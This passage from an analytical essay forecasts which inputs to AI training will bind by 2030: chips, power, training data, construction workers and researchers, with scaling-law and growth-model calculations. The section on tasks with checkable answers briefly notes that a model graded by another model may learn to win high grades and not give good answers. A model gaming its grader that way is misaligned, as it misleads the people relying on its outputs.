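The chip forecast has been accurate so far. It projected production growth of 30 to 100 percent a year, and Epoch AI assumed that chip speed would rise 44 percent a year. Together, these imply that the computing power of new chips grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page that collects its findings on hardware, puts the actual growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Shipments can still jump. The total computing power of the Google TPU chips that Broadcom delivered doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

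The total stock of chips is also on course to support a training run with 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If one run can use about a quarter of the world's chips, as the 2024 study assumed, the stock would have to reach about 385 million. To get there in time, it would have to grow 1.9-fold a year, slower than recent growth in sales.

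Power grew much faster than projected. The 2024 study projected that AI data-centre capacity in North America would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 gigawatts in 2030. That is 47 percent a year, which would have given about 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Worldwide capacity had reached about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The US share is probably between half and 72 percent, the latter being Epoch AI's estimate of the share of AI compute that has gone to the United States since 2022. US capacity was therefore probably 15 to 22 gigawatts, which the 2024 study projected for 2028 or early 2029. Patel said in March that the United States would add about 20 gigawatts during 2026. If he was roughly right, the country is passing the study's central estimate for 2030 four years early.

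Some of this gap may come from measurement. In August 2025, *Scaling Intelligence*, by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, put US AI capacity at only 5 gigawatts. Capacity surely did not triple in the following four months, so at least one of the estimates must be far off. The starting figure of 3 gigawatts may also have been too low. Still, only a very large error would remove the whole gap.

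Epoch AI's weakest assumption was that the leading company would devote 80 percent of its capacity to one training run. By 2025, according to Epoch AI, the industry was dividing its power about equally among training, experiments and serving users. If the largest run used one third of the company's capacity instead of 80 percent, the central estimate of its power would fall from 8 gigawatts to a little over 3.

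Training runs have at best kept up with the trend. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP on a cluster with a peak capacity of around 150 megawatts. The largest runs known in mid-2024 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Quadrupling that every year gives 8 × 10^26 in mid-2026, and the largest models of 2026 took between 10^26 and 10^27. Even from the top of that range, reaching 2 × 10^29 by 2030 would require compute to grow 3.8-fold a year for four years. Companies have far more power than the study projected for this date, but have not used it to train correspondingly larger models.

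According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report commissioned by Google DeepMind, a leading training run uses only about 2.5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity while it is in progress. Training runs can therefore grow faster than the total stock for some time, and the report projects that they will grow 4- to 5-fold a year while the stock grows 2.3-fold. At those rates, a single run would reach a quarter of the stock in three and a half to five years, depending on how much the duration of runs increases. After that, runs could grow only as fast as the stock, unless companies trained for longer. According to the report, there is no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030, though shortages of chips or energy are among the most credible causes of a slowdown.

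Packaging ran short, then memory, while some companies had chips they lacked the power to run. These shortages don't disprove a claim about which input will be scarcest in 2030, but Epoch AI itself has moved away from its 2024 ranking. Its December 2025 article, mentioned earlier, argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The 2024 study had already called power possibly "more malleable" than chip production and noted that the energy industry is less concentrated.

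### Whether power will bind

The largest forecasts of AI's power needs are forecasts of demand, and people sometimes quote them as if they showed a shortage. EPRI uses the relation

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency).

With compute growing 4-fold a year, run length by 26 percent and efficiency by 40 percent, the power needed for a training run grows by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.40) ≈ 2.3-fold a year. EPRI expects run length to grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year over the next few years, because companies do not want to spend more than a few months on a model while better methods keep appearing. Growth in power could then reach 2.9-fold a year. The largest run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and all US AI data centres together would need more than 50. The difference between 2.2- and 2.9-fold annual growth, compounded over five years, accounts for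 the whole range from 4 to 16 gigawatts.

The relation holds only if compute keeps growing whether or not companies can lengthen their training runs. EPRI warns that companies that can't might accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters. Epoch AI, summarising the same forecast, says that the forecast does not model supply limits in detail and that its upper end may not be feasible.

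Those who expect a shortage usually start with the grid. Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs warning that power could severely limit the growth of AI in the United States. It contrasted this with China, where Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, had toured AI centres and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem". A Washington Examiner opinion article, *America has the chips. Here's what it's missing in race with China*, makes a similar case. It notes that prices rose by more than 800 percent in one year in the capacity auction that the grid operator PJM uses to pay power stations for being available when demand peaks. The increase is good evidence that the region is short of capacity at those times, but much weaker evidence of a shortage during the rest of the year or for data centres that generate their own electricity.

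Dylan Patel first considers power from outside the grid. Only three companies make the large, efficient gas turbines, but his firm tracks 16 makers of gas-powered equipment, including converted aircraft engines, ship engines and fuel cells. He expects each of these sources to supply tens of gigawatts and all of them together to supply hundreds. He thinks about half of new data-centre capacity will have its own generation by the end of the decade. On-site generation is less efficient, but buyers can afford it because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. He also estimates that enough batteries and backup plants to cover peak demand would free a fifth of the US grid, or about 200 gigawatts, though he admits that the regulation would be difficult.

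This is a strong case against a power shortage in the next few years, but it does not fit easily with his chip forecast. If factories produced 200 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, data centres would need 240 to 260 gigawatts of new supply that year, because cooling and electrical losses add 20 to 30 percent. He hopes to free a fifth of the grid, but that is a one-time gain and would not cover even that year's requirement. The three large turbine makers together might produce 60 gigawatts a year, and AI would get only part of it. For comparison, the United States added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas power a year between 2000 and 2010, according to Epoch AI.

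Adding up the years gives a similar result. If AI got every EUV tool, chip production in the table above would total almost 500 gigawatts from 2026 to 2030, and data centres would need over 600 gigawatts to run all those chips. With half the tools, they would need around 400, of which the United States would account for nearly 300 if it kept its present share of over 70 percent. The power sources Patel describes could plausibly cover the smaller amount, but the larger one would use up most of their capacity. His conclusion that chips will run short before power is therefore safest if AI has to leave many of the EUV tools to other industries. If it does not, the two limits are close together, and small errors in either forecast could reverse their order.

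A shortage of construction workers could limit building in either case. The 1.2-gigawatt site that Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has employed about 5,000 people. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" and expects companies to respond by assembling more of each data centre in Asian factories.

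The disagreement is partly about timing and place. A utility in Virginia may have no power to offer a new data centre in 2027, even though a developer in Texas could have gas engines running by then. The effect on global AI progress depends on whether these faster alternatives can grow enough to make up for the slow grid. So far they have, judging by how far capacity has exceeded the 2024 projection. But capacity has only reached about 30 gigawatts worldwide, and the forecasts for 2030 require several times as much.

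## Estimates of how much training data is left

Chips and electricity limit training by how quickly companies can get more of them, whereas text is a stock that people have built up over decades and that grows by only a small fraction each year. AI companies have been enlarging their datasets much faster than that, so if both trends continue, a single training run will eventually need all the text that exists.

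Running out of data, or exhaustion, means that developers have no new text left to add to a dataset. They can still train later models on the text they already have.

### Calculating an exhaustion date

The date comes from the same calculation as the crossover between chips and power:

years until exhaustion = ln(stock ÷ largest dataset) ÷ (ln growth of datasets − ln growth of stock).

Forecasters measure both the stock of usable text and the largest training dataset in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One token is about 0.8 English words. If the stock is 300 trillion tokens and grows by 5 percent a year, while the largest dataset has 10 trillion tokens and grows 2.4-fold a year, the dataset will match the stock in ln 30 ÷ (ln 2.4 − ln 1.05) ≈ 4.1 years. These are roughly the figures for 2024, so the stock would run out around 2028.

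Varying the growth of the stock of training data between 0 and 10 percent a year moves the date when the data runs out by only about six months. A tenfold error in the size of the stock moves that date by 2.8 years. The growth rate of training datasets matters about as much as the size of the stock. Past data are consistent with datasets growing 1.9-fold to 3-fold a year, which puts exhaustion between 3.2 and 5.7 years away.

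### The 2022 and 2024 estimates

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) made separate forecasts for high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and selected web pages, and for everything else people write online. It projected dataset growth in two ways, from the historical trend and from the compute developers would have. In 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published a revision that treated public text as a single stock.

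| Forecast | Stock | Median date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, high-quality text | 9 trillion words (4.6 to 17 trillion) | 2024 | 2023 to 2025 (90%) |
| 2022, low-quality text | 740 trillion words (69 trillion to 71 quadrillion) | 2032 or 2040, depending on method | 2028 to 2048 (90%, both methods) |
| 2024, usable public text | about 300 trillion tokens (100 trillion to 1 quadrillion) | 2028 | 2026 to 2032 (80%) |

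The 2024 estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. The published median, which accounts for uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval of 130 trillion to 2.1 quadrillion. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of web text without making their models much worse, and that they could train on it several times. Training three times on a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens would give about 300 trillion tokens of training data.

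Epoch AI, where the team worked, attributes the difference between the two papers to two findings from 2023; the web did not grow enough in between to explain it. The first finding was that carefully filtered web pages train models better than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. The second was that models can be trained on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. The 2022 paper had listed better extraction of good data from poor sources among the developments that could make its forecast wrong.

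The paper's forecast of demand was quite good. Datasets reached the supposed limit when predicted, then kept growing. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the paper's central estimate of all the high-quality text in existence, about 11 trillion tokens.

The 2028 date is based on the assumption that developers choose the model size that performs best for a given amount of training compute, which takes about 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Many developers train smaller models on more text because these are cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculated that developers would run out of text in 2027 if they used five times as many tokens per parameter, and in 2025 if they used a hundred times as many.

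Developers of the largest models rarely publish the size of their datasets, but it can be roughly estimated from training compute. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so at 20 tokens per parameter the best dataset for C operations has √(20C ÷ 6) tokens. For the largest models of 2026, trained with 10^26 to 10^27 operations, this is 18 to 58 trillion tokens, or 41 to 129 trillion with five times as many tokens per parameter. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The 2024 forecast implied about 58 trillion by 2026. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, which would have meant 137 trillion.

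Villalobos and colleagues expected training data to run out when training compute reached about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If compute quadruples every year from its 2026 level, it will reach that level between 2029 and 2031, a little later than their median estimate but within their range.

These dates estimate when training data will run out, not when progress will stop. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022) projected that high-quality text, its main concern, would run out by 2026, and said only that exhaustion "might slow down ML progress". The calculation assumes that methods stay the same, but a shortage gives developers a reason to change them.

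Even with a fixed dataset, developers can train larger models. Under the Chinchilla law, a widely used formula from 2022,

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where loss measures how badly a model predicts new text, N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the part no model can remove. In a well-balanced run, the other two terms are about equal, so an unlimited increase in model size removes nearly half of the avoidable loss. Achieving this by scaling data and model together would take roughly 50 to 100 times the compute. Epoch AI similarly puts the possible gain at up to two orders of magnitude of compute, after which progress from this source levels off. Like the two-input examples with an elasticity below 1, the fixed input sets a ceiling, but a fairly distant one.

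### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what a repeated token is worth. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an identical model that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted the formula

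effective data = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))],

where U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first. The table shows what this implies for a model of fixed size.

| Passes | Effective data (unique text = 1) | Compute per effective token (fresh text = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 6.3 |

Training for four passes over the same text is almost as good as training once on four times as much text, and it uses about the same compute. By the hundredth pass, nearly all the additional compute is wasted. Developers can also enlarge the model while they repeat the data, but this takes a lot of compute. With 100 million unique tokens, reaching the lowest loss took about 7,000 times as much compute as the most efficient single pass.

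Later work is less optimistic about heavy repetition. In the earlier formula, an extra pass never does harm, but models trained on the same text too many times memorise it and get worse at predicting other text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore keep the Chinchilla law and add a penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so it is larger for large models and small datasets. They trained the model that each formula recommended for the same data and compute. With 500 million tokens, their formula recommended a model of 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while the earlier formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes. The larger model predicted text better.

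*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeated tokens directly by comparing training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token's second reading was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh token. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four to ten passes, with the higher figure for models that read many tokens per parameter. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula puts this point at about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong also found that with 500 million unique tokens, their fitted loss was lowest at 164 million parameters and about five passes. Within the range they covered, using more compute made the loss worse, however it was divided between model size and passes. Most of their models had fewer than 400 million parameters, so the exact numbers may not hold for models thousands of times larger. On all of this evidence,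 four passes appear safe, but sixteen do not unless the training method changes.

Better training methods can get more out of limited data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note that web text grows by 3 percent a year while training compute quadruples. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens and used much stronger weight decay, which discourages large parameter values and therefore memorisation. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, this combination would match the standard method while using 5.17 times less data. An ensemble of eight models takes eight times the compute of one, but a single small model trained to imitate it kept 83 percent of the benefit.

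Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a smaller gain in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They hide random words in a second copy of each text and train on both copies, which requires running the model twice at every step. They estimate that the benefit is equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique text.

Latency also limits how quickly developers can substitute compute for data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that repeated data works better with smaller batches, which require more sequential updates. The latency ceiling on training runs restricts these updates, so adding more chips to meet a deadline may not help. A company could have the chips and power for a long run on repeated data and still be unable to finish it in time.

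### Filtering, other media and generated text

Filtering takes little compute compared with training. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so a classifier with 100 million parameters could process 500 trillion tokens of web text with 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth or less of the compute in a leading training run. But filtering improves the text by discarding most of it, which leaves fewer unique tokens and more need to repeat them. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helps mainly with noisy datasets, and that mixing in computer code could double the effective number of tokens, even for tests that involved only ordinary language.

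Images and video would add less training data than their size in bytes suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images are equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and video to about 1.35 quadrillion. Epoch AI's 2030 projection assumed that other media would triple the available data, which would last a little over a year if the amount used for training grows 2.4-fold annually. Image and video tokens take as much compute per token as text, and a video token may improve a language model less. Private messages and closed social networks could delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, but their users never agreed to have their data used for training, and no single company holds all of it.

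Companies could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the wages at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Models can write text far more cheaply than people can. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and training takes about 6. If the model generating the text is the same size as the one being trained, generation therefore adds about a third to the compute used for training. If the generator is ten times larger, generation takes over three times as much compute as training.

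Most developers have a model rephrase existing web pages rather than write from nothing, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) notes that they now devote substantial compute to this. The method in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), for example, used 5 times as much compute as repeating the original text for a model with 400 million parameters, and 2.6 times as much for one with 1.1 billion. Generating the text accounted for only 19 to 27 percent of the total. About two-thirds of the extra compute went to longer training on the enlarged dataset, which developers would also have needed with the same amount of new human text.

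Rephrasing can help a model learn more from a document, but it can't supply facts the document lacks. Models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose some of the variety of human writing. Villalobos and colleagues note that mixing in human text reduces this loss.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning relies less on existing text. A model attempts a problem, an automatic checker scores the attempt, and training makes successful approaches more likely. In mathematics, the checker can compare an answer with the known solution or verify a proof. In programming, it can run the code. DeepMind trained its geometry system AlphaGeometry entirely on generated problems and proofs.

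Producing this data takes compute for every attempt, including the failed ones. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, each 10,000 tokens long. It then generates a million tokens, on average, for each correct solution, which takes about 33 times the compute needed to train on that solution once. If the success rate rises to one in ten, generation takes only about 3 times as much compute as training. If the model never solves a problem, using more compute yields no correct solutions. Someone also has to supply the problems and the checkers, though models can help with both.

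Training on generated data works much less well where answers can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that generated data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. A program can't easily tell whether a legal argument would persuade a judge or whether a business plan is sensible. A second model can grade the answers, but the first may then learn to get high grades rather than give good answers. If experts grade the answers instead, the constraint becomes a shortage of skilled people rather than of data, and adding chips doesn't relieve it.

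Other answers can be checked, but only slowly. A drug trial shows whether a treatment works, but it takes years and can enroll only a limited number of patients. In such fields, new data takes time to produce, just as a power station takes time to build.

Much of AI research is programming with measurable results, so a shortage of data in these fields could produce the split that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which narrow capabilities accelerate and broad ones do not. The split would be smaller if skills learned in mathematics and programming carry over to these fields. They probably do to some extent, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and a model can't reason its way to facts that nobody has recorded.

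### Whether data limits models now

Lovelace and colleagues write that "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck." Elon Musk has said that AI companies have exhausted all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes both claims. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes the field as entering a period of abundant compute and limited data.

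The experiments in these papers can't establish whether developers face a shortage of training data, because the researchers created the scarcity themselves. Kim and colleagues limited their models to 200 million tokens when the web had hundreds of trillions. Such experiments show what developers could do in a shortage. The largest developers' behavior is better evidence of whether one exists.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in the growth of the largest training runs to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. It cites an estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work. This suggests that compute is the binding constraint. The dataset sizes also suggest this, since 18 to 58 trillion tokens is well below the roughly 100 trillion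 unique tokens of usable web text in the 2024 estimate. However, developers who use many more tokens per parameter may already be close to that amount.

The best text is scarcer. Lovelace and colleagues point out that datasets for mathematics, code and less common languages are often far smaller than the available compute could use, and that developers filter aggressively, repeat selected sources and add specialised material late in training. These workarounds indicate a real shortage. Adding more web pages of average quality would probably improve a leading model very little today, while more expert-written material in the right field could improve it a lot. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "data" to mean both.

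Developers have also come to depend less on the stock of existing data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, though larger initial training still helps. It says a shortage of data or energy could plausibly slow progress before 2030. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says developers may overcome a data shortage relatively smoothly as models learn from their own actions in simulations and the real world. It adds that simulations could take up a large share of future compute.

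Better algorithms may let developers get more out of the remaining data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Anson Ho and co-authors that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning it has the same effect as adding data. If so, effective data can keep growing after the supply of new text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues, who include Ho, were more cautious and said nobody knew what fraction of the gains came from using less data.

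Comparing what laboratories spend on data and on compute may not reveal a data shortage. Epoch AI observed in 2024 that the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on acquiring data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. A reversal now seems less likely, even in a severe shortage, because many of the remedies involve buying more compute. When a company produces training data by having models rephrase web pages or attempt mathematics problems, many of them unsuccessfully, the expense appears in its accounts as computing costs.

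## Population, workers and the supply of researchers

Every other input in the AI supply chain takes people to produce. Electricians wire the data centres, technicians align the mirrors in EUV tools, and experts grade the answers that no program can check. An electrician's apprenticeship lasts four or five years, while a specialist in lithography optics needs about a decade of study and practice. The number of people who could do research in 2060 depends partly on how many children are born over the next ten years, and employers can't raise that number by offering better pay.

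### Construction crews

Patel and Dean's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* is the source of the earlier figure of more than 400,000 workers for 100 gigawatts of data centres, which is scaled up from about 5,000 at the 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene. That is about 5 percent of the 8 million construction workers in the United States. But the country has only 800,000 electricians, and if half of the workers had to be electricians, the buildout would need a quarter of them.

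Patel and Dean present this as a naive estimate and expect larger projects to use labour more efficiently. Its main weakness is that 5,000 is the number of workers at one site at one time. Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI campus in Abilene moves to phase two* reports that work began on the first buildings in June 2024 and on six more in March 2025, with completion due in mid-2026 and a peak of nearly 5,000 workers. By November 2025, Crusoe thanked 7,000 people who came to the site every day, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. Scaling up from 7,000 gives 583,000 workers for 100 gigawatts.

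A crew of 5,000 working for one year does as much as a crew of 2,500 working for two, so worker-years are a better unit. If an average of 3,500 people worked at Abilene for two years, the site took 7,000 worker-years, or about 6 per megawatt. This is close to the figure in CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by a Washington think tank, which assumes 5 worker-years per megawatt of data centre and another 6 per megawatt of power generation. The number of people at work at any time is then

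workers = megawatts completed per year × worker-years per megawatt.

Dylan Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026. Building at that pace takes 100,000 workers, or 220,000 including those who build the power stations. Keeping 100 gigawatts under construction, with each site taking two years, would mean completing 50 gigawatts a year, two and a half times Patel's figure for 2026.

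The consultancy Chmura cites a workforce study with a lower estimate of peak employment, 0.7 to 2.0 workers per megawatt, compared with 4 to 6 at Abilene. Part of the difference comes from Crusoe's faster schedule. The study assumes 18 to 36 months per building, while Crusoe planned to finish its last six buildings in about 15 months, which takes a larger crew for the same work. Crusoe's count may also include people building the site's own power plant. Counting worker-years adjusts for the schedule, but the low end of the study's range is still only about 1 per megawatt, so the labour needed for a given amount of computing is uncertain by a factor of several.

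CSIS may also underestimate how much there is to build. It lowers its projection of power needs in 2030 from 80 gigawatts to about 50 because chips run only about 60 percent of the time. That is reasonable for electricity use, but electricians have to wire a hall for all its chips, including idle ones. The excluded 30 gigawatts of data centres would take another 150,000 worker-years.

Rising wages suggest that these workers are already scarce. Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026), in *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*, report that data-centre projects are raising pay in the skilled trades and making homes and other buildings more expensive. AI companies are outbidding other builders for electricians, much as chip designers outbid phone makers for factory space, so labour is a fairly soft constraint for AI. But Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*,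 warns that shortages of skilled workers could slow construction even though companies have billions to spend.

Companies can also change what they build so that they need fewer workers. Patel and Dean estimate that powering a 1-gigawatt data centre entirely from solar panels that follow the sun would take 20,000 acres and 30,000 installers. They add a correction from the energy writer Austin Vernon, who thinks that panels fixed to the ground would need about 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers. Each fixed panel produces less electricity, but panels are cheap compared with installers' time. A forecast that multiplies gigawatts by today's crew sizes leaves out this kind of substitution.

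### Specialised engineers

Higher pay can bring an electrician to a new site within weeks, but it does much less to increase the supply of people who make the optics for EUV tools. Dylan Patel guesses that Carl Zeiss has fewer than a thousand of them. Another thousand would be a tiny fraction of the world's engineers, but each would need a degree, often a doctorate, and then several years working beside someone who already does the job. Experienced staff would have to take time from production to teach them, so a company that trains more people may produce less at first. Hiring experienced staff from a rival solves one company's shortage but doesn't increase the world's total.

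A student who starts training in 2026 is betting on demand in 2036, and today's salaries are a poor guide to it. Gas turbine manufacturers take a similar risk when they decide whether to build a factory, but they can ask customers to share it. Today's enrolments are more useful to forecasters than salaries because they put a rough upper limit on how many new specialists can start work in the early 2030s.

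This lead time seems to be getting longer. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams, probably because they had more to learn before they could add anything new. *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (Kenny, 2023) compares the stirrup, whose inventor had to understand horses, leather and iron, with the Covid-19 vaccines, which required doctoral-level knowledge of RNA and much else.

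### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

In most economic models of long-run growth, technology improves because people have ideas, so the number of researchers limits the pace. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in the whole US economy by total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional labour and capital do not explain. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. The spending data also include software, books, music and films, so the estimate counts some people who would not usually be called researchers. Since the 1930s the estimated number of researchers has risen 23-fold, while growth has slowed somewhat. Research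 productivity, which is growth divided by the number of researchers, has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year. At that rate it halves about every 14 years, so the number of researchers has to double in that time to keep growth steady.

An average for the whole economy could be misleading if people keep moving into new fields, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual technologies. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year. It fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85 percent of the companies in their sample.

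These figures depend on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as an improvement of a fixed percentage, so researchers who add the same number of transistors every year count as having fewer and fewer ideas. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) count patents instead. They find that American companies now obtain more patents per unit of research. Companies whose patenting grows faster still tend to have faster productivity growth, by about as much as before. But the productivity growth that patents don't account for has declined. Something other than a shortage of ideas may therefore be slowing these companies down.

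The disagreement matters for anyone who expects more researchers, human or artificial, to speed up growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from a Washington think tank, points out that if Bloom and his co-authors are right, adding researchers is the right remedy. If the slowdown has another cause, more researchers would still help but wouldn't solve the main problem. Patents are a loose measure of ideas, since companies can split one invention into several applications. But the link between patents and productivity growth has stayed stable, which is some evidence that companies haven't simply been splitting inventions more often. The new finding is less persuasive for chips, where progress is measured by counting transistors and the need for 18 times as many researchers still has to be explained.

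### Technology when the population shrinks

If progress needs a growing number of researchers, a shrinking population is a problem. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out how large a problem. Women in high-income countries have about 1.7 children on average, well below the two or slightly more that would keep the population steady. In the simplest version of his model, everyone has the same small chance of having an idea, and technology A grows at the rate

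αN × A^(−β),

where N is the population and α a constant. The number β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If it is zero, they don't get harder, and a constant population produces constant growth. If it is 3, doubling the level of technology makes the next one-percent improvement eight times as hard.

Suppose the population now falls at a constant rate η, so that N = N₀e^(−ηt). Multiplying the growth equation by A^β and adding up all progress from today to year t gives

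(A ÷ A₀)^β = 1 + (βg/η) × (1 − e^(−ηt)),

where A₀ is today's technology and g its present growth rate. As the years pass, e^(−ηt) shrinks to nothing, and technology approaches a ceiling:

final level ÷ present level = (1 + βg/η)^(1/β).

If β is 3, the value that fits Bloom and his co-authors' data, and g and η are both 1 percent, this is the cube root of 4, or about 1.59. Technology would never improve by more than another 59 percent.

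The ceiling exists because only a limited number of people will ever live. A population that shrinks by 1 percent a year has only as many person-years ahead of it, and so only as much thinking, as a population that stayed at today's size would have in a century.

| Population decline per year | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
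| 2% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The table shows the final level of technology relative to today's, with present growth of 1 percent a year. The column for β = 0 is relevant to the dispute over research productivity because it shows that even if ideas are not getting harder to find, technology still reaches a limit when the population keeps shrinking, though a higher one. Jones also considers the case where researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so that losing half of them reduces the output of ideas by less than half. With the values that fit the data in that case, the final level is about 1.9 times today's.

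Jones reports that technology takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling. Those figures appear to assume that population declines by 0.5 percent a year; at 1 percent, his formula gives about 50 to 75 years.

For the next few decades, the end of growth in the number of researchers matters more than any later decline. With β = 3 and present growth of 1 percent again, keeping growth at that rate requires 3 percent more researchers every year. If their number stays constant, growth falls to 0.53 percent a year after 30 years. If it shrinks by 1 percent a year, growth falls to 0.42 percent. Most of the slowdown happens even without a decline in researchers, so a forecaster who waits for the population to peak before considering their supply will be late to predict it.

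### How many people do research

The model treats everyone as a part-time inventor, so it leaves out the easiest way to get more researchers, which is to move a larger share of people into research. The US population has less than tripled since the 1930s, while research effort rose 23-fold, so most of the increase came from devoting a larger share of people and money to research. That share can keep rising for a long time, though not forever. If the world quadrupled it immediately and kept it there, the ceiling on technology in the main example would rise from 1.59 to 2.35 times today's level.

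Kenny thinks the main untapped source of researchers is the many people with the talent to innovate who never get the chance, because of where they were born or because of discrimination. He is less hopeful about gains from education in rich countries, where education levels are already high and rising more slowly than before. Researchers there are also getting older. He forecasts that progress will slow considerably but continue as long as there are people, a milder outcome than the one Jones derives.

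Julian Simon, who won the bet about metal prices, regarded people as the one resource that was becoming scarcer. Kenny quotes his reasoning, which applies the same price test to people as to copper. Wages had risen all over the world even as the population grew, so employers were paying more for an hour of someone's time. Rising wages are a good sign that human work is valuable, but wages mostly reflect what people produce today. Much of the benefit of a new idea goes to people who never pay its inventor, so a researcher's wage can be well below the shadow price of research.

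### Hanson's race with population decline

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, that the economy keeps growing as it has until the population peaks in about 30 years, and that it then shrinks as fast as the population does. On these assumptions, innovation would then almost stop, perhaps for centuries, unless human-level AI arrived first to replace the missing people.

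To see how much innovation remains, he compares two economies that start at the same size. One shrinks, halving every H years, and produces a finite total over all future time. The other grows, doubling every D years. The growing economy matches that total after

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D) years.

The world economy has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980. If women have an average of 1.48 children, the population halves in two generations, or 60 years, and the period after the peak produces 43 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives a total of 73 years' worth.

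| Children per woman | Population halves in | Innovation left, in years at the familiar pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 |

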